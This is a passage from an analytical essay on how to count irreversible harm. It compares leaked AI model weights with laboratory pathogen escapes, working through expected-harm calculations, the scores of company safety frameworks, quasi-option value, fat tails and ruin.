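Righetti's model estimates deaths per year while an AI system with certain abilities is available, but not how long the system remains available. For a leak, this duration, *T*, is again the missing factor.

His figures imply that the more capable AI adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. If a model with these abilities leaked four months before a free one could match it, the leak would add about 4,000 deaths. If free models took three years to catch up, it would add 36,000. If a developer discovered the problem in a hosted model and withdrew the model after a month, it would add only about 1,000.

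These totals assume that the risk starts immediately and stops when the advantage ends. An attacker might need months to prepare, so one month of access could add much less than a twelfth of the yearly figure. But someone who obtained a complete plan from a hosted model in its first week could still use that plan a year after the developer withdrew the model.

The harm also depends on who can use the model. Righetti's yearly figures cover about 220 million people outside the small group with doctorates in laboratory biology. If a spy agency steals a model and keeps it secret, none of these people get access. Even after a public leak, some could not afford to run a very large model. Righetti assumes attackers have budgets of $10,000 to $1 million, and renting hardware that can run Kimi K3 costs about $46,000 a month. However, one person with enough money could run the model for many others.

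Duration can also decide whether the harm crosses a threshold. Righetti values 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, which he gives as the level of "severe harm" in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for catastrophic risks. By this method, a leak of the same model would cause about $33 billion of expected harm with a four-month lead, which is below the threshold, and about three times the threshold with a three-year lead.

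A dollar amount does not show whether the damage can be repaired. It counts a hundred billion dollars of lost trade the same as a hundred billion dollars' worth of deaths, though a country can recover from the lost trade.

### Irreversibility in developers' rules

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. These policies describe how the companies identify catastrophic risks and keep them within limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

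Stelling and colleagues argue that AI companies should identify risks and choose safeguards in advance. Other industries improved safety by learning from accidents, but some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, which would leave little opportunity to learn. This argument addresses when a company should act, but not how much more weight it should give a permanent loss than a temporary one.

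Their ideal framework would state the greatest risk a company will accept, as a probability and a severity. Severity would have to include duration, as it does in the pandemic estimates. But every company scored below 25 per cent for defining such a limit, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. If a framework has no numerical limit, the company has no figure to adjust when a harm is irreversible.

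The irreversibility of a weight leak could still change a threshold. The ideal framework pairs each warning sign with a required level of protection. If a model's test scores reach a certain point, for example, its developer must have a certain level of security or pause. A company could account for irreversibility by requiring protection against theft at a lower score than protection against misuse, because it can tighten a hosted model's filters after discovering a problem but cannot secure weights that someone has already taken.

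Stelling and colleagues divide safeguards into measures against theft, measures against misuse and additional evidence that a system is safe. Many of the measures against misuse stop working after a leak. They also recommend updating safeguards when new tools make an old model more dangerous. A developer can do this for its own service but not for a stolen copy, so its plan for a leak would need measures outside the model, such as warning software companies about flaws the model can find.

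Several companies compare their risk with that of competitors. This makes some sense for a leak, because a stolen model adds less harm if an equally capable one is already freely available. But the comparison can also weaken standards across the industry. If each company is allowed to accept slightly more risk than its rivals already create, the total can rise substantially without any one company appearing responsible for much of it.

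Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would score 54 per cent. The scores measure written commitments, and a company might do more or less than it promises. Scoring also involves judgement, and the criteria are based on earlier work led by one of the researchers, Siméon Campos.

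These frameworks now have some legal weight. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must give its AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. California requires large developers to publish theirs and can fine them up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The maximum fine is about a hundred-thousandth of the $100 billion that Righetti uses as the figure for severe harm.

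## How to count a loss that cannot be undone

Developers' safety rules often mention irreversible harm without saying how much more it should count than reversible harm. The answer depends on whether "irreversible" describes the release, the harm or the loss of later choices. Nobody can recall model weights after a public leak, so the release itself is irreversible. A death from an infection is an irreversible harm. A release can also take away later choices, such as a developer's option to withdraw a model. An argument about one of these may not apply to the others.

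Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of irreversibility. According to *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility*, a review of environmental research, scientists use "irreversible" either for a final end or relative to some period of time. The relative sense fits the 1977 influenza, which nobody could take back but which stopped circulating after 32 years.

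Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time only moves forward. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets that afternoon back. Losing a wisdom tooth is also permanent, but it doesn't justify special precautions. On this reading, a permanent change matters only if it is harmful and reasonably large, so irreversibility is one part of how serious a harm is.

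| | Escaped pathogen | Publicly leaked weights |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo the release? | Often, in effect, by ending every chain of infection | Almost never, because private copies remain |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Not the deaths | Not the deaths, though victims may recover some money |
| What choices remain? | Isolation, treatment and vaccination | Better defences and fewer new downloads, but no withdrawal |

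Deaths are equally permanent whether an escaped pathogen or a leaked AI model causes them. But people remain exposed to leaked model weights indefinitely, whereas most escaped pathogens die out.

### A worked comparison

Suppose that an uncontained release does 600 units of harm, whether it involves a pathogen or a set of weights. A unit could be ten deaths or a million dollars, as long as it means the same in both cases. Suppose also that public-health staff stop 90 per cent of pathogen escapes after 1 unit of harm. The average escape then costs

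0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 600 = 60.9 units

A public leak gets no such reduction, because no response brings the copies back. It causes the full 600 units of harm, almost ten times as much as the average escape.

This result depends on the assumption that the leak does as much harm as an uncontained epidemic. Whether it does depends on how long the harm lasts. Suppose that the leak adds 10 units of harm a month:

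| What happens after the leak | Months of added harm | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| The developer recalls every copy | 1 | 10 |
| Free models catch up | 4 | 40 |
| Neither happens for five years | 60 | 600 |

If free models catch up with the leaked one after four months, which is close to some of the measured lags, the leak does less harm than the average escape. The two do equal harm if catching up takes just over six months. An irreversible release can therefore do less harm on average than one that the authorities usually contain.

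The averages don't show how much the typical outcomes differ. Nine escapes in ten cause 1 unit of harm, compared with 40 for the leak, and the tenth causes 600. A laboratory could have many small escapes and wrongly conclude that escapes are harmless.

If staff contained 95 per cent of escapes instead of 90, the average harm from an escape would fall from 60.9 units to about 31. For a public leak, the nearest equivalent to better containment is to shorten the period of added harm, for example by helping software companies fix the flaws that the model can find.

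### Several years of risk

Now suppose that a laboratory and an AI company each have a 2 per cent chance of a release every year. With the five-year duration, the company's expected harm is 12 units a year, compared with 1.2 for the laboratory. If the risk in each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one release in five years is

1 − 0.98^5 = 9.6 per cent

For the laboratory, that percentage counts two escapes as one, as Klotz and Sylvester's worst case did, although each escape has its own 10 per cent chance of becoming an epidemic. The laboratory's expected harm depends on the average number of escapes, 0.1 over five years, and comes to 6.1 units.

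A second public leak of the same weights adds little harm, because anyone who wants the file can already get it. The chance of at least one leak is therefore the right figure to use, and it gives an expected harm of about 58 units instead of 60. The correction is much larger when leaks are common. At a 20 per cent yearly risk, the company would average one leak in five years but have a 33 per cent chance of no leak, so the expected harm would be 403 units, not 600.

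This shortcut works only for a single set of weights that has become public. A company that trains a stronger model every year has a new set of weights to lose each time. Ten companies with different models of equal value to a thief, each with a 2 per cent yearly risk of a leak, would together have a 64 per cent chance of at least one leak in five years. The harm from secret thefts can also add up, since a second thief may have different aims and better resources than the first.

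Pathogen escapes are not always independent of each other either. If the first escape causes a pandemic that leaves most people immune, a second escape of the same strain would infect few people. But laboratories have contained most escapes before anyone outside gained immunity, so the next one is as dangerous as before.

Once a company's weights are public, spending more to protect that file achieves almost nothing, and the money would do more good protecting the next model. A laboratory that has contained an escape, however, still has strong reason to spend money on preventing another.

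### Counting duration twice

The five-year leak does 60 times as much harm as the leak that the developer recalls after a month. The only difference is that its harm lasts longer, because nobody can recall the copies. The 600 units therefore already account for irreversibility.

Suppose the company then multiplies the 600 by five because the leak is irreversible. It gets 3,000 units, but no victims suffer the extra 2,400. The company would be counting the leak's irreversibility twice, and might spend money on preventing leaks when that money would prevent more harm elsewhere.

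A multiplier is reasonable if the original estimate leaves out duration, as Righetti's yearly figures for AI-assisted attacks do. The multiplier is then the number of years for which a leak adds to the risk. This has a clear meaning, and researchers can compare it with evidence on how quickly free models catch up. No such evidence supports a factor of five for "irreversibility".

Uncertainty about duration also belongs in the estimate of duration. If there is an 80 per cent chance that free models catch up in four months and a 20 per cent chance that the harm lasts for 60, the expected harm is

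0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 600 = 152 units

That is almost four times the most likely result. A company that used only the most likely duration would badly underestimate the risk. A multiplier might bring the estimate closer to the truth by luck, but calculating the average directly would be better.

Multiplying the average rate of harm by the average duration can also give too low a figure if the models that do the most harm per month keep their advantage longest. Suppose half of all leaks do 5 units of harm a month for 4 months, and the other half do 15 units a month for 20 months. Multiplying the averages gives 120 units, but the two kinds of leak do 20 and 300 units, which average 160. The remedy is again to calculate the harm of each case before averaging.

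Some permanent losses are hard to measure in a single unit. Sunstein argues that people who mourn an extinct species have lost something unique, which they value in a different way from money. This is a good reason to report deaths, lost species and financial losses separately, but not a reason to multiply them all by the same number.

### The value of waiting

Environmental economists have another reason to be careful with irreversible steps. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether authorities should preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging, an example that Sunstein retells. If the authorities preserve the forest now, they can still allow logging later, but if they allow logging now, anything they later learn about the forest's value comes too late. Claude Henry published a related analysis the same year.

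An irreversible step gives up the chance to decide after learning more. Arrow and Fisher introduced the term quasi-option value for what is lost. The idea applies directly to a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights.

Suppose publishing an AI model brings 10 units of benefit in each of two periods. There is a 15 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it now also does 100 units of harm, 20 in the first period and 80 in the second. By the start of the second period, tests will show whether the model is dangerous.

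| Decision | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now, with no way to recall the weights | 20 − 0.15 × 100 | 5 |
| Wait, and publish only if the tests find no danger | 0.85 × 10 | 8.5 |
| Publish now, and recall the weights if they prove dangerous | 10 − 0.15 × 20 + 0.85 × 10 | 15.5 |

An analyst who compared publishing now with never publishing would recommend publishing, because its value is 5 and the value of never publishing is 0. Waiting is better than both, even though it gives up all the benefits of the first period. Publication with recall would be better still, but nobody can count on recalling public weights. A hosted service comes closest to publication with recall, since the developer can switch it off.

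The gain from waiting comes from being able to act differently in different cases. If the developer reached the second period without any test results, publishing would be worth 10 − 0.15 × 80 = −2, so it would do better not to publish and get 0. With the results, it publishes only a safe model and gets 8.5 on average. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula for two possible actions:

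quasi-option value = average of the better result in each case − better of the two average results

This cannot be negative, because someone who knows the facts can always make the choice they would have made without them. In the example it is 8.5 − 0 = 8.5.

OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses a different definition. It compares waiting with the best decision the developer could commit to immediately, which gives 8.5 − 5 = 3.5. Fisher argued that his formula is equivalent to the option value financial economists use for investments. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* disputes this, and the example supports the objection because the financial option value is also 3.5. The two definitions lead to the same decision here, but anyone quoting a quasi-option value should say which definition they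 are using.

### Why this is not an extra harm

Quasi-option value corrects a mistake in the analysis and is not the missing multiplier. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explain that it is not a separate benefit if analysts already account for what they expect to learn. Analysts need the correction when they replace an uncertain future with its average and forget that they could decide later. The table compares all three decisions properly, so subtracting another 3.5 or 8.5 from the value of publishing would again count the same thing twice.

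Quasi-option value also does not increase the harm of a leak that has already happened, because the developer no longer has a release decision to postpone. The loss to count is only the harm the leak does from then on.

The correction can be large or small. In a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, described by the OECD, it mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa, the cost of committing before learning more was over 75 per cent of the average amount respondents would pay for improvements. These studies provide little evidence about weights or viruses, but they show that no standard percentage would work for every irreversible decision.

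An irreversible step can still be the right one. In the example, publishing now is better than waiting if the chance that the model is dangerous is below about 11 per cent. Arrow and Fisher likewise argued that irreversibility reduces the benefits of a development project, and that the authorities should then weigh the remaining benefits against the costs as usual.

### If only release teaches anything

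Waiting is worth 8.5 in the example only because the tests produce results. Without tests, the developer would know no more in the second period than it does now. Its best decision after waiting would then be not to publish, which is worth 0, while publishing immediately is worth 5.

Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that only development provides from information that people can get without it. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off the Californian coast to find out how much oil is there, but botanists can study the medicinal properties of forest plants without clearing the forest. The case for some development is stronger if people can learn only by developing, although a small amount may be enough.

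Developers can learn a great deal about a model without publishing its weights, by testing it privately, giving outside researchers access or offering it as a hosted service. Some things are harder to learn this way, such as what thousands of people would do if they could fine-tune it without limits. A developer could publish a smaller or older model first to find out more, though the results might not apply to its strongest model.

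Virologists can study a virus without releasing it, so they face a similar question earlier, when deciding whether to make one. Some argue that they have to make more transmissible viruses in the laboratory to know which natural ones to worry about. If that is right, postponing these dangerous experiments would leave virologists without that knowledge. They would lose less by waiting if they could learn as much from harmless virus fragments or animal samples.

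### From publishing to creating

Nobody chooses to have an accidental leak, so quasi-option value applies to the decision to create or store something that might leak. Suppose that the developer in the example trains the model and offers it only as a hosted service. If the weights stay secure, the result is the same as publication with recall, worth 15.5. If they leak during the first period, the result is the same as irreversible publication, worth 5. With a leak probability of *p*, creating the model is worth

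15.5 − 10.5*p*

At a 2 per cent risk of a leak, not waiting yields 15.3, compared with 8.5 from waiting. The developer should wait only if the chance of a leak is above two thirds. The possibility of an irreversible loss is therefore not enough to justify delay.

The threshold falls sharply if a leak is much more damaging. Suppose a leaked dangerous model does 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, while the hosted version still does only 20 before the developer shuts it down. A leak is worth 20 − 0.15 × 1,000 = −130 on average, and waiting is better if the chance of a leak exceeds 4.8 per cent.

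Waiting here means not training the model yet, so the developer would have to learn about its dangers from weaker models or from research elsewhere. If it could learn nothing without training the model, waiting would be worth 0 and the threshold would rise to 10.7 per cent. The decision depends almost as much on what the developer could learn while waiting as on its security.

Storage involves the same trade-off on a smaller scale. A developer that finds a model too dangerous to use could keep the weights for further study or delete them. If the weights have a 2 per cent chance of leaking each year and a leak would do 600 units of harm, the expected harm from storage is 12 units a year. Unless the research is worth more than that, deletion is better, particularly as the developer could train the model again if it later had a good reason to.

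Laboratories can make this calculation for dangerous virus samples too. Destroying a sample removes the risk that it will escape from that laboratory, but may also remove the chance to develop a test or vaccine from it. Virologists can sometimes rebuild a virus from its genetic sequence, so destroying a sample is easier to reverse but gives less protection.

### Learning does not always favour caution

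Intuitively, a developer that expects to learn more soon should do less now. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proves that when the choice is between a completely irreversible step and one that leaves every option open, the case for the irreversible step weakens the more a person expects to learn. Similarly, he shows that a planner who can turn any share of some farmland into roads paves less at the start if better information is on the way.

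The result is different for a person who is deciding how much to save and will soon learn more about investment returns. Spending money is irreversible, which is a reason to save more and keep their options open. But better information will also let them invest more wisely and make them better off in future, which is a reason to spend more today. In Epstein's model, the balance depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value to someone as they become richer. People save more if their risk aversion is below 1 and less if it is above 1.

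Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a substance whose harm builds up with use, such as a greenhouse gas. They compared a society that expects scientific progress with one that faces the same risk but expects no progress. The first society has a reason to delay sacrifices until it knows whether they are necessary. It also has a reason to act early, because it will adjust its later use to what scientists discover, which can leave it more exposed to the risk.

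Early action is better only if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion. Prudence measures how strongly people save when their future income becomes more uncertain, and absolute risk aversion measures how much they dislike a gamble of a fixed size. For people whose relative risk aversion is the same at every level of wealth, it must again be below 1. Gollier and colleagues describe their conditions as quite restrictive but plausible.

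Other economists think the usual result holds more often than this suggests. *The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect* extends the result to more kinds of problem but finds that it fails if people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

Publishing a model's weights resembles Epstein's simplest case, because a developer must either publish them or keep them private. In that case, the prospect of better tests clearly favours waiting. How many dangerous experiments to run and how powerful a model to train are matters of degree, and the benefits of going ahead may help society deal with the risks. For these decisions, the prospect of learning more later is not enough to determine whether to slow down.

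### Fat tails

A harm can be irreversible without being catastrophic, and Sunstein (2006) proposes separate principles for the two in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*. He recommends paying to keep a later choice open for irreversible harm, as in the example of waiting, and taking special precautions against the worst cases for catastrophic harm.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, gives a mathematical reason to worry about the worst cases. When people know too little to put a firm limit on the damage, their uncertainty produces a "fat tail", which means the probability of a loss falls only slowly as the loss gets larger. Weitzman finds that the effect of the fat tail can easily outweigh the effect of discounting future losses.

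Suppose a loss of 10 lives has a probability of one in ten, a loss of 100 one in a hundred, a loss of 1,000 one in a thousand, and so on. Each possibility adds one expected death, so the expected death toll grows without limit unless the series stops. If the probability instead started at one in a hundred and fell a hundredfold at each step, the expected toll would stay below 0.12 deaths.

Weitzman calls his most extreme result the dismal theorem. Nordhaus, a fellow economist, explains that when fat tails combine with strong risk aversion, the average does not exist, so standard cost-benefit analysis cannot give an answer. When these conditions do not hold, the worst cases may still dominate the estimate, but analysts can calculate it.

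Deaths from a single event cannot exceed the number of people alive. If the series in the example stopped at a billion deaths, the expected total would be nine. That total is finite, but the rarest event adds as much to it as the most common one. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing a billion lives adds one expected death, and so does a one-in-ten chance of losing 10. Including future generations, as in the estimates of human extinction, would raise the limit enormously.

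Duration can have a fat tail too. Suppose that a leaked model always keeps its advantage for at least a year, and that the chance of the advantage lasting longer than *t* years is 1/*t*, up to a maximum of 100 years. The advantage would end within two years in half of leaks, but the average would be 5.6 years because a few advantages would last for decades. At 10 units of harm a month, the average leak would cause about 670 units, while one of median duration would cause 240.

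If the chance instead fell as 1/*t*², the average would be only two years. The oldest leaked language models are only a few years old, so no one has enough data to tell which curve is more accurate. The possibility of a very long advantage is a good reason to use an average that includes it, but an additional multiplier would need some other justification.

Fat tails are at least as much of a problem for pathogens as for leaked model weights. A single influenza virus accounts for almost all the recorded deaths from laboratory escapes. A company that gave leaks extra weight because of their worst cases would have to do the same for laboratory accidents, and the comparison between the two might not change much.

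### Ruin

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme risks, and several colleagues argued in 2014 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails for risks of ruin. They used "ruin" to mean total, global and irreversible harm, such as human extinction. If people keep taking even a small risk of ruin, they will almost certainly be ruined eventually.

If the chance of a containment failure is 2 per cent a year, the chance of at least one failure is 64 per cent over 50 years and 87 per cent over a century. An investment that grows by 5 per cent a year, but has a 2 per cent yearly chance of losing everything, is worth on average 17 times the original amount after 100 years. But 87 per cent of investors have nothing by then, and the average is high only because the other 13 per cent have about 131 times what they started with.

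This is a strong argument against repeatedly risking extinction, because no survivors would be left to benefit from the successes. It is much weaker for a leak that does 600 units of harm. Such a leak might be terrible and permanent, but people could recover from much of the damage, improve their defences and benefit from other technologies. The argument therefore depends on whether a particular model or virus could cause ruin, which we cannot infer just from being unable to recall it.

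Ruin is inevitable only if the yearly risk does not fall quickly enough. If a 2 per cent risk halved every year, the chance of at least one failure would stay below 4 per cent however long people continued the activity. The long-run danger of a new technology therefore depends on how quickly its safeguards improve.

Taleb and his colleagues defended a precautionary principle, a rule that calls for protection against a serious threat before scientists have proved it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists two common objections, that such rules are redundant and that they are irrational. A rule would be redundant if it only repeated what a careful estimate of expected harm already shows. It could be irrational if it forbade an action because of a tiny risk while ignoring a greater risk from doing nothing.

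Supporters of a firm limit on the chance of extinction can reply that careful estimates are rare and that governments have often ignored early warnings. Such a limit is harder to dismiss than a calculation with dozens of uncertain inputs, but it would have to apply to every option. A ban on a certain kind of virus research, for example, could also carry a risk of ruin if it delayed protection against a natural pandemic.

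### Losses from waiting

Caution can also cause irreversible losses. Sunstein gives the example of a country that burns less fossil fuel to limit climate change and builds nuclear power stations instead, which carry permanent risks of a different kind. The country may also be unable to recover the money it spends on cutting emissions. Sunstein therefore prefers to speak of "irreversibilities", and thinks the right decision depends on the size and likelihood of the losses from each option.

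The OECD similarly points out that the planet may continue to warm while governments wait for better climate science, so an analysis of waiting has to include the damage that builds up in the meantime. For an AI model, that damage might be software flaws left undiscovered because defenders didn't have the model. For research on a virus, it might be deaths that a vaccine could have prevented in a natural outbreak.

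In the publication example, waiting gives up 10 units of benefit in the first period. If the benefit were 14 units a period, publishing immediately would be worth 28 − 15 = 13, and waiting would be worth 0.85 × 14 = 11.9. The developer would then do better to publish immediately, even though it could never recall the weights. The two choices are equally good when the benefit is about 13 units a period.

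Some of those benefits could be lives saved, and the death of a patient while a developer waits for test results is as permanent as a death caused by the model. If irreversible deaths deserve extra weight, both should get it. Counting each death five times would make preventing deaths more important relative to saving money, but it would not change which decision leads to fewer deaths.
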